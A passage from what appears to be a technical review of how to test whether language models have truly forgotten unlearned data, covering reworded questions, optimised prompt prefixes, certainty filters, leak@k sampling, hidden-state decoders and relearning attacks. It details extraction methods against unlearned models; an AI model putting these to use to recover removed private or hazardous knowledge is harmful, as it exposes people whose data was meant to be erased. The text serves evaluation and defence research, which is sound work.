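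They tested this more directly by training a copy of a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions. They then optimised a prefix on this copy, using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions and gave them to the base model, which hadn't had the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The base model had not been through unlearning, so the gain can't have come from recovering knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

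Feng and colleagues conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. Alternatively, the base model may have already known some of these answers, and the prefix may have made it better at choosing letters. Another of their results fits this second explanation. With an Enhanced GCG prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when they checked its open-ended answers. Under either explanation, a higher score with the prefix doesn't prove that unlearning had left the knowledge in place.

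They therefore recommend that tests add as little information as possible, and that researchers set and disclose an "injection budget" for attacks. For ordinary rewordings, the budget could be zero new facts. The tester could enforce this by listing every content word in the new question that has no counterpart in the original, which would have flagged the word "imaginary".

### Putting the same questions to a model that never learned the fact

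The best control is to ask a retrained model the same questions, with the same decoding settings and the same number of answers. Skow and colleagues make this comparison when they calculate R for a particular form of the question. If the retrained model gives the correct answer about as often as the unlearned one, the answer probably comes from the question or from general knowledge.

By this standard, the leak in the FPE example is almost certainly real. A model that had never seen the author could hardly have produced the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from "imaginary author". A stranger wouldn't include the extra word, so it changes who the result applies to, but the name still came from the model.

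The control can't detect a rewording that has lost its meaning, because both models fail to answer and nothing looks wrong, so the tester also needs the original model's score. The control is imprecise for single wordings, too. If a retrained model gives no correct answer in 20 attempts, its true rate of correct answers could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Optimised prompts are harder to control for. A prefix tuned to the unlearned model may fail on the retrained one only because their parameters differ, and the tester would then mistake an answer supplied by the prefix for one the model remembered. A fairer comparison would search for a prefix separately on each model, with the same effort and examples.

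If no retrained model exists, a model released before TOFU, such as Phi-1.5, can take its place. But it may also lack patterns that a retrained model would have learned from the retain set. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although the researchers had expected no transfer from one invented author to another. A model without any TOFU training would therefore set the baseline for guessing too low.

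### Checking four rewordings of one question

The question from the FPE example asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956, meaning 8 September. The correct answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Of the four candidate rewordings below, the third comes from Cheng and colleagues and the others are invented.

| Candidate | Same meaning and answer? | Added information | Change in form | Decision |
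| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What is the complete name of the writer born in Kuwait City, Kuwait on 08/09/1956?" | Yes | None | 2 of 15 words | Keep as one of many |
| "An author was born in Kuwait City on August 9, 1956. Who is it? Give the full name." | No, wrong date | A false date | Several sentences | Reject |
| The FPE rewording, with "imaginary author" and "8th September 1956" | Yes | "Imaginary", and which number is the month | A few words and the date | Report separately |
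| "I'm looking for an author who was born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. Could you tell me their full name?" | Yes | None | Statement and request | Keep |

The rejected candidate could still produce a genuine leak, since the city and year are correct. But if the model didn't give the name, the tester couldn't tell whether it had forgotten the name or was confused about the date. The last candidate uses "their" to avoid the hint that "herself" gave in the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and keeps the date in numbers so that the question doesn't move closer to the training answer.

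The tester would then put the accepted candidates to the original model, to see whether it can answer them, and to the retrained model, to see whether it can guess. The FPE rewording changed both the date and the description of the author, so asking four versions, using each form of the date both with and without "imaginary", would help show which change brought the name back.

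## Can the model's own certainty identify the most revealing questions?

Even after a tester removes every faulty rewording, most of the valid ones may not make the model reveal anything. If only a few cause leaks, the mean leakage rate over the whole set will be low. Cheng and colleagues worry that this makes unlearning look more successful than it was. They address this with Input Distribution Sampling (IDS), the filter inside FPE, which keeps a rewording only if the unlearned model answers it with at least as much certainty as it answers the original question.

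Removing a rewording that no longer asks the original question corrects an error. But the model's answers to a valid rewording are part of its behavior, even if they never leak anything. Dropping that rewording changes what the test measures from average exposure to something closer to the worst case.

### How the filter works

IDS takes one question from the forget set and proceeds as follows:

1. A second language model writes K candidate rewordings.
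2. The tester samples m answers to the original question from the unlearned model.
3. For each answer, the tester computes the probability that the unlearned model gives to that whole answer.
4. The average of these m probabilities becomes the threshold.
5. The original question goes into the accepted set.
6. For each candidate, the tester samples m answers and averages their probabilities in the same way.
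7. Every candidate whose average is at least as high as the threshold joins the accepted set.

FPE then draws new answers to the accepted questions and scores those for leakage. The reference answer plays no part in the selection.

The invented example below uses three candidates and four answers to each question. The last column gives the true leakage rates, which the tester doesn't know at this stage.

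| Question | Probabilities of the sampled answers | Average | Decision | Leakage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.10, 0.04, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.065 | Always included | 10% |
| Candidate A | 0.30, 0.30, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.24 | Keep | 60% |
| Candidate B | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | Reject | 0% |
| Candidate C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep | 0% |

The mean leakage rate over all four questions is 17.5%. Rejecting B, which leaks nothing, raises it to 23%, the effect Cheng and colleagues want. C also leaks nothing, but it passes because the model nearly always gives the same refusal. Rejecting C as well would raise the mean to 35%.

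As m grows, the average for each question approaches

Σ π(y | x)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to question x. This is the probability that two independent answers are identical, word for word. IDS therefore selects the questions to which the model repeats itself most, whatever it repeats.

### The evidence for a link with leakage

IDS is based on the idea that a model should be more certain of an answer it has retained. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the unlearned model from the Kuwait City example, using the 200 questions in its forget set. For each rewording of a question, they computed the cumulative log-probability of each answer (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities) and averaged it over the answers. They compared this average with the upper bound on the mean leakage score, calculated with the formula from Scholten and colleagues.

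The model's certainty and the leakage bound rose together. Across rewordings, their correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most of the 200 questions and below 0.2 for only a few. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that certainty accounted for 36% to 64% of the variance in the bound, so it was clearly informative on this model. However, the bound did not always vary much between rewordings. For one of the four questions the paper plots, it ranged only from about 0.26 to 0.36.

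All of this evidence comes from one model, one unlearning method and one data set, and it concerns a slightly different measure from the one in the filter. Cheng and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of perplexity, which adjusts for an answer's length, but they test it with cumulative log-probabilities, which don't. The filter averages raw probabilities instead of logarithms, and the two averages can rank rewordings differently. Suppose the four answers to one rewording have log-probabilities of −2, −20, −20 and −20, and those to another are all at −5. The second rewording has the higher mean log-probability, −5 against −15.5. But the first has the higher average raw probability, 0.034 against 0.007, almost entirely because of one answer.

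### Certain answers that reveal nothing

A case like candidate C is plausible. In the door code example, the model starts its answer with "Not" 70% of the time and gives the full code 17% of the time. If it has only one way to continue after each wrong opening, the average for IDS is about 0.53, mostly because of the refusal. A rewording that brings out the code in 60% of answers and the refusal in the other 40% has an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so IDS rejects it. But IDS accepts a rewording that the model always refuses to answer, because its average is 1.

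Unlearning can produce this kind of empty certainty. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on biology questions from WMDP. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models were extremely certain about the first token of their answer, although training had lowered the probability of the correct one. When the multiple-choice questions had "I don't know" as a fifth option, these models often chose it, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". After the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The models' certainty had reflected the option's position rather than its content.

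Training a model to refuse creates a further difficulty. Gu and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" mostly learned to link the phrase to particular patterns in the question. The refusal often failed when the wording changed, and the models retained much of the knowledge. A very certain refusal of the original question would set the threshold, so a rewording that got past the refusal would count only if the model answered it with even greater certainty.

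Ordinary models can also give wrong answers with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly, and found that 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Many correct answers came with low certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports similar errors, in which the wrong answer had a high probability and repeated samples hardly varied in meaning.

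A certainty filter can even make a test more lenient. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models about facts related to a deleted one. A judge then tried to infer the deleted fact from the related facts that the model affirmed with enough certainty. When the researchers required more certainty, fewer related facts reached the judge and unlearning appeared to work better.

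In one case, a model had become unsure whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge could still infer it from two related facts, which the model affirmed with entropies of 0.51 and 0.44 (lower values mean more certainty). The experiment's entropy limit was 1, and a limit of 0.4 would have removed both facts. The case shows that uncertain knowledge can leak too, although it is only an analogy because these were related facts and not rewordings.

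### Short answers and repeated questions

The probability of a whole answer falls with every token, because each step multiplies it by a number below 1. The Kuwait City example suggests how this could work against IDS. The wrong name was a two-word answer, while the correct name came at the end of an eleven-word sentence. If the model had given each word a probability of 0.9, the wrong answer would have a probability of 0.81 and the correct one 0.31. The paper doesn't report whether this rewording, which motivated the procedure, would pass the filter.

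Answer length can also distort the evidence for the filter. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures of certainty using seven scorers. If a scorer's errors are unrelated to certainty, they only add noise. But if a property of the answer, such as its length, affects both the scorer and the certainty measure, their results can correlate for reasons unrelated to correctness.

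Whole-answer probability, a measure of certainty, favours short answers. So does the F1 version of ROUGE-L, a measure of correctness that penalises extra words. When answers were scored by word overlap or embeddings, length alone predicted correctness about as well as proper measures of certainty did. When language models judged the answers, length was the worst predictor of those compared.

Cheng and colleagues don't state which version of ROUGE-L they used. If they used F1, their correlation could arise partly because both measures favor short answers. If they used recall, a longer answer has more chances to match the reference, so length would tend to weaken the correlation.

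Recall can also give a high score to an answer that repeats the question but gets the fact wrong, as Reisizadeh and colleagues found on TOFU. A model may well be more certain when it copies most of its answer from the question, so some of the correlation could come from copying rather than from revealing the secret. Repeating the analysis with an entailment scorer or a judge would show how much of the correlation remains.

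### The comparison that is missing

Cheng and colleagues don't compare filtered with unfiltered rewordings in either the main experiments or the appendix, so it is unknown how much IDS improves the test, if at all.

FPE's higher scores don't show that it describes the model more accurately. Cheng and colleagues require the result to be at least as high as the score on the original question, and a procedure designed to meet that requirement will tend to give higher scores even if they aren't more accurate. IDS doesn't guarantee that its result will meet the requirement, either. If C were the only candidate to pass in the example above, the mean would be 5%, half the original question's rate.

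A fair experiment would start from one pool of valid rewordings and compare those that IDS accepts with the same number chosen at random. The tester would sample fresh answers to both sets and score them with a method that checks for the secret itself. If the accepted rewordings produced no more leaks than the random ones, the model's certainty would not help identify revealing questions.

The experiment should also include a simpler method for comparison. IDS already samples m answers to every candidate, so a tester could score those answers for leakage and keep the rewordings that leak. Selecting by certainty avoids this scoring, which can take longer than generating the answers, and it might identify a risky wording before any of the few sampled answers leaks. A tester who can read token probabilities, as IDS requires, could also compute the probability of the reference answer under each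 wording. This measures certainty about the right answer, but only in one exact phrasing.

### What a bound means after filtering

An upper confidence bound computed from accepted rewordings applies only to rewordings that pass the filter. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates pass and leak in 30% of answers. Without data on the other 80, the mean leakage rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. The original question also needs to be counted separately, because the tester always includes it instead of drawing it at random. If 20 random rewordings pass and give one clean answer each, the 95% bound for passing rewordings is 14%, and counting the original as a 21st clean answer would make that bound slightly too low.

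Which rewordings pass also depends on chance. In the door code example, a tester who drew four answers to the original question would get four refusals about 24% of the time, which would make the threshold 0.70 instead of about 0.53. Testing more candidates doesn't average out this error, because they all have to meet the same threshold. Larger samples would reduce it, but the paper doesn't report K or m.

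Using the same answers to select rewordings and to measure leakage also inflates the measured leakage rate. Suppose a rewording produces one particular revealing answer with probability 0.30, and the remaining probability is spread thinly across many other answers. With four sampled answers and a threshold of 0.10, the rewording passes only if at least two of the answers leak. When it passes, an average of 57% of those four answers leak, almost double the true rate. Four fresh answers would average 30%.

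FPE as written avoids this error because it draws new answers after filtering. Reusing the old answers to save computing time would reintroduce it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the same mistake among developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best prompt's score. In tests on eleven open models, that score could be too optimistic, and correcting it could change which version to deploy. Their method repeatedly splits the benchmark, using one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to measure them.

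*Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection in randomised experiments, notes that splitting the data removes the bias from selection but leaves less data for the estimate, which widens the confidence interval. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the precision. In a leak test, the tester could select rewordings with the first half of the answers and measure leakage with the second, then do the reverse.

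### Comparing models that received different questions

Because IDS selects questions using the unlearned model's own answers, it can test two models on different questions and reverse their ranking. Suppose model X leaks 10% of the time on the original question and 20% and 50% on two rewordings, while model Y leaks 15%, 25% and 60%. X leaks less on every question. But if the filter keeps only the more revealing rewording for X and only the less revealing one for Y, the mean leak rate, including the original question, is 30% for X and 20% for Y.

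Training can influence which questions a model receives. For example, the version of NPO with less varied answers would have very high certainty on the original question. If this effect didn't carry over to other wordings, hardly any of them would pass, and FPE would be left with little more than the original question. That wouldn't mean that little knowledge remained, since this version leaked slightly more than plain NPO in the leak@k test.

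The remedy is to ask every model, including the retrained one, the same questions, and to avoid basing the choice of questions on just one model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used models to filter the easy items out of ordinary language tests. The filtered tests were harder, but the ranking of models became unstable and depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score dropped disproportionately. A tester who wants a filtered set could pool the rewordings that pass the filter for any of the models and ask every model all of them.

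### Strictness and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues justify the filter by saying that the test must be strict to avoid overly optimistic results. This is a reasonable priority when deciding whether to release a model, because nobody can take back a leaked password, while a false alarm leads to more testing.

However, the argument supports IDS only if the filter makes the test stricter, and confident refusals and rejected leaks can make the test more lenient. A strict score is also unsuitable for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know how often ordinary users would see someone's address needs an estimate for ordinary wordings, and a researcher choosing between two unlearning methods needs errors that affect both equally.

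Testers can meet both needs by reporting the filtered and unfiltered results side by side. This takes little extra work because IDS already samples answers to every candidate during selection, so the tester only has to score them. In the example with 100 candidates, if the 80 rejected ones leak 1% of the time, the tester would report a mean leakage rate of 6.8% over all rewordings and 30% over the 20 that passed, along with the rate for the original question. These results would show that the filter had found a risky group of wordings. If the two rates were nearly equal, or the filtered one were lower, they would show that certainty had not helped find leaks on that model.

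## Do models trained to pass these tests really forget?

Several groups have used the measurements described so far to build unlearning methods that train a model to leak less, and some of these methods get far lower leakage scores than NPO or gradient difference. But a low score is harder to interpret when the model was trained to achieve it. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to do well only on the questions, samples and scorer used in training. To tell which happened, a tester needs wordings and scoring rules that weren't used in training.

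### Making answers less varied

Repeated sampling finds more than greedy decoding only if the answers vary. Scholten and colleagues therefore train the model to give nearly the same answer each time someone asks a question from the forget set. This is the version of NPO with less varied answers in the earlier tables. It relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy is

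H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

It is zero when one token has all the probability. The training minimises

L = L_NPO + λ_f × (mean entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (mean entropy on the retain set)

The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers the entropy of answers to forget-set questions. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps answers to other questions varied.

The entropy term doesn't distinguish between a refusal and a secret. In the door code example, the entropy of the first token is zero whether "Not" or "4" has all the probability, so the NPO term has to make the model settle on "Not". The entropy term also covers the later tokens of the forget-set answer. After "4", the model already gives "1" a probability of 0.90, and lowering the entropy there would, by itself, make the model more certain of the rest of the code.

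A second step, adaptive temperature, averages the probability of the most likely token over the answer and sets the decoding temperature to 0 if this average exceeds a threshold. The model then answers greedily on questions where it has become very certain and samples normally on the rest. This step doesn't protect a model that people can download, because they can leave it out.

On TOFU, the standard deviation of the ROUGE-L scores approached zero as λ_f increased. With a negative λ_r, answers to unrelated questions varied more than under plain NPO. But in the later leak@k test, NPO with the entropy term leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

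That later test wasn't a full replication. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a version without the retain-set entropy term or adaptive temperature, and they trained it at a tenth of the learning rate they list for NPO. Their curve shows that the answers still varied a lot. If the model had always given the same answer to each question, leak@k would have stayed at its starting value of 0.246 instead of tripling. The experiment therefore shows that adding an entropy term doesn't guarantee uniform answers, but it provides little evidence about a model whose answers are uniform.

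Neither group reports testing the method on reworded questions, and Scholten and colleagues list its restriction to fixed inputs as a limitation. Rewording could undo both steps. If the model is less certain about a new wording, its average falls below the threshold and the software samples as usual.

### Using rewordings in training

Cheng and colleagues bring rewordings into the training with their contrastive embedding loss (CEL). It extends RMU with a term that pushes the model's intermediate values for a question away from those the original model computed for rewordings of that question:

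max(0, τ − average distance)

Once the average distance reaches the margin τ, this term is zero and the pushing stops.

They find the rewordings by running IDS, the certainty filter from the last section, on the model before unlearning. They then group similar rewordings and keep the one nearest the centre of each group, which usually leaves two to four rewordings per question.

They judged CEL with FPE, their own test, using ROUGE-L as the scorer. These are the results for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, next to the best score that any of six other methods achieved in each column:

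| Share of TOFU to forget | Mean, best other method | Mean, CEL | Standard deviation, best other method | Standard deviation, CEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| 5% | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.114 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.037 |

CEL halved the mean only when the model had to forget 5% of TOFU, and hardly changed it when the model had to forget 1%. The standard deviation fell by more than a third in every case. At 5%, the model also performed slightly better on other questions than with any rival method.

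The rewordings contributed little to this. When Cheng and colleagues used only the original question in the new term, the mean stayed practically the same. Adding rewordings reduced only the standard deviation. The formula suggests that this is because the model being unlearned processes only the original question during training, and the rewordings enter through values that the original model computed. The loss therefore doesn't directly control how the unlearned model responds to a reworded question.

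The test rewordings also come from the same procedure as the training rewordings, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the training rewordings out of the test. A fairer test would use other kinds of wording, such as questions that people wrote or the same question in another script.

The scorer is also a problem. CEL keeps RMU's steering towards a random vector, which should make the model answer forgotten questions with gibberish, and gibberish shares few words with a reference answer. Since even a fluent wrong answer can score high on ROUGE-L, a mean of 0.08 probably reflects broken sentences as well as missing facts. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can tell how far this score is below the proper target.

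### Training on the model's own leaks

Most unlearning methods train on one fixed answer per question, so they may miss other answers that reveal the same fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues respond with RULE, short for robust unlearning under leak@k. It starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, then repeats three steps:

1. Sample several answers to every question in the forget set and the retain set.
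2. Score the answers, and add those that reveal the forgotten fact to the forget set. Add good answers to retain-set questions to the retain set.
3. Run the unlearning method again on the enlarged sets.

On TOFU, they drew 20 answers to each forget-set question and five to each retain-set question, and went through the steps three times. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

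When RULE is combined with gradient difference, leak@k is 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.041 at k = 128, compared with 0.835 at k = 128 for gradient difference alone. The average score on the retain set rose from 0.364 to 0.397, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the lower leakage.

RULE trains only on leaks that appear in its samples. If a revealing answer had a constant probability of 1%, it would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once in the 60 answers from three rounds. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 6%. Training on the leaks it does find may also suppress similar answers, which would help explain why so little leakage remains at 128 attempts.

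However, the TOFU test used the same 400 questions as the training, in the same wording, and the same entailment model as the scorer. If that model overlooks certain revealing answers, RULE never adds them to the forget set, and the test doesn't count them either. The result is good evidence that RULE removes the leaks it trains on, but it leaves open what happens with a new wording or another judge. (At 0.041, the model also reveals far less than the retrained model, so it misses the formal goal of unlearning.)

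The MUSE-News experiment is closer to an independent test. Its forget set consists of articles, so Reisizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write training questions from them and checked by hand that none overlapped with the test questions. They started from the BLUR-NPO model and again measured leak@k with ROUGE-L.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
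| No unlearning | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

RULE still leaks less than the other methods at 128 attempts, but only modestly less than BLUR-NPO, and it leaks slightly more on the first attempt. It also has the lowest retain-set score in the table. The contrast with TOFU would be consistent with much of RULE's success there depending on training with the test questions, but it doesn't prove this, because the model, the scorer and the starting point also differed. Repeating the TOFU experiment with reworded test questions would separate these explanations.

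Partial model collapse (PMC), which Scholten and three other researchers proposed in 2025, also trains on sampled answers, but it trains the model towards answers it already gives rather than away from its leaks, as RULE does. As Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it, PMC draws several answers to each forget-set question, has a preference model choose one, and trains the unlearned model on that answer, so it doesn't need the correct one. PMC is named after model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on their own output, which it deliberately causes for the forget set.

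In the door code example, 17% of sampled answers contain the code. Suppose the preference model sees three answers per question and always chooses one without the code if it can. It then chooses an answer with the code only when all three contain it, which happens about 0.5% of the time. A model that learned to imitate these choices perfectly would leak the code at that rate after a single round.

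PMC's low leak@k scores came with a large loss on the retain set. The scores are again for the original TOFU questions, so they don't show whether the collapse extends to other wordings.

CUSE, the method for models that take images and text, also works on freshly sampled answers. Ding and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and instruct it not to disclose the target information. The student model learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing those instructions. The training gives more weight to tokens that depend strongly on the target, which it finds by replacing the person's face in the picture and identifying details in the question, then checking which tokens become less likely. The training doesn't rely on reworded questions, yet CUSE's low scores hardly changed when GPT-5.4 reworded the test. Among these methods, CUSE provides the best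 evidence that forgetting can carry over to new wordings, although the picture stayed the same.

### Steering towards a retrained model

Divergence Decoding, by Merchant and Levy, aims directly at the behaviour of a retrained model. The difference between its two small models, p trained with the forget set and q without it, estimates how the large model P would change if someone retrained it. For each token, the method adjusts the large model's score before converting the scores to probabilities:

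new score = score from P + α × (score from q − score from p)

This is equivalent to multiplying P's probability for each token by (q/p)^α and rescaling. The adjustment is zero when both small models give a token the same probability, and the token's probability falls when only p gives it a high one.

Suppose that the three models give the following probabilities for the first token of the door code answer:

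| Token | Large model | Small model with the code | Small model without it | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "4" | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| "Not" | 6% | 12% | 54% | 48% | 58% |
| "9" | 4% | 8% | 36% | 32% | 38% |

The choice of α therefore matters. On TOFU, an α of about 1.5 matched the retrained model best. Raising α to 3 suppressed the forget set further, but the privacy score fell from 0.95 to 0.64 because the model had moved past the retrained one. In a real application, a developer would have to choose α without this comparison because nobody has the retrained large model.

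The steered model and the retrained model both scored 0.78 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. Merchant and Levy also trained a version to imitate the steered output, and this version doesn't need three models at once. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for NPO, and its leak@k curve is the one that matched the retrained model's.

That match is a better result than an extremely low score. But leak@k repeats the same question, and Merchant and Levy don't describe any test with reworded questions.

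There is reason to expect the steered model to handle rewording, since the small models also process every new question. The method could still fail if the large model can still answer a reworded question and the small one can't. On TOFU, the large model had eight billion parameters and each small one had one billion. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a one-billion-parameter model lost a good part of its TOFU knowledge when the wording changed. If that happened here, p and q would give similar scores, and the large model's answer would pass through almost unchanged. The imitating version has a further weakness because it learned the correction only on the forget set and no longer uses the small models for new questions.

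### Knowledge that stays inside the model

All the tests so far use only the model's answers. Those answers depend on the model's hidden states, the intermediate values that each layer computes while processing a question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, a September paper with the same main title as the one by Wei and colleagues.

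They first prove that a model can keep information in its hidden states without showing any of it in its output. The last step of a language model turns the final hidden state into one score per token and then converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as two tokens with scores of 7 and 6. If a change in the hidden state raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same at any temperature. A fact stored this way would be invisible at that step, however many answers a tester sampled.

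The proof shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning methods cause it. To look for retained facts in real models, the researchers trained a new decoder for each layer to produce the forgotten answer from that layer's hidden states. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the remaining 20%.

One MUSE-News question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The NPO model answered 2004, but a decoder attached to one of its later layers produced the correct year, 2005. Across TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more information than appeared in the models' answers. RMU did better than NPO on the usual WMDP multiple-choice test, but decoders writing free-form answers recovered more from its hidden states than from NPO's.

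Some of the knowledge the decoders recovered may have come from their own training rather than from the unlearned model. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a decoder trained on most of them could learn an author's genre from one question and use it to answer another. The paper doesn't list a control using a model retrained without the forgotten data. If a decoder trained the same way on that model did equally well, the knowledge would be coming from the decoder. The MUSE-News test is also small, with only 20 questions (20% of 100).

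The same paper proposes PARS, which trains the model so that such decoders fail. In the results table for TOFU, PARS has a leak@64 of 73.7%, compared with 75.9% for NPO. (The paper's introduction gives a much larger reduction than this table shows.) Training against decoders therefore did little to stop leaks under repeated sampling, so a developer concerned about both would need to test the model with decoders and with repeated sampling.

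Few people can use a model's hidden states to recover a secret, because people who can only chat with the model never see them. Anyone who downloads the model can read them all.

### Restoring knowledge with a little training

Anyone who holds the parameters can also train the model further. In a relearning attack, the attacker briefly trains the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set to see whether it recovers the rest. The hidden-state study used 75 training steps, with four examples per step on MUSE-News. It then scored the models from 0 to 100 on how closely their continuations of the forgotten articles matched the original wording, and on how well they answered questions about the articles.

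| Model | Word for word, before | Word for word, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| Simplified NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

NPO seemed to have removed the text of the articles almost completely, but 75 steps of the attack brought back most of the original score. Testing the model's answers before the attack would not have shown that this was possible.

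But the increases reflect new learning as well as recovered knowledge. Gradient difference and simplified NPO ended up well above the model that had never been through unlearning, so the extra steps must have taught them some of the text. The attack trained on part of the forget set, which the test also covered. A fair control would give a retrained model the same 75 steps, and only the unlearned model's lead over that control would be evidence of retained knowledge. Testing on articles left out of the attack would strengthen that evidence.

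On TOFU, relearning had a smaller effect on NPO, raising its leakage from 18.6% to 20.4%. PARS's leakage started lower, at 13.0%, but also rose to 20.4%.

### Leaks outside the tested answers

Attackers can also change their prompts based on the model's replies. Rybak and colleagues found that this adaptive search recovers more forgotten answers than 1,000 samples of one fixed prompt.

A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software, also produces text that never appears in its final answer, such as search queries, files, and messages to other programs. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a delivery. The agent types a supposedly forgotten address into a search engine, then replies only that the delivery is booked. A scorer that reads only the reply would record no leak, even though the search company had received the address. Testers can still use sampling and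 confidence bounds, but they have to count a run as a leak if the secret appears in anything the agent writes or sends.

A developer who claims that a model has forgotten something should therefore state the test conditions. For the TOFU model trained with RULE, the evidence supports the claim that asking each of the 400 original questions 128 times, at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, will produce at least one answer that the entailment model counts as a leak for about 16 of them. The developer would need separate tests for other wordings, for agents, or for people who can retrain the model.
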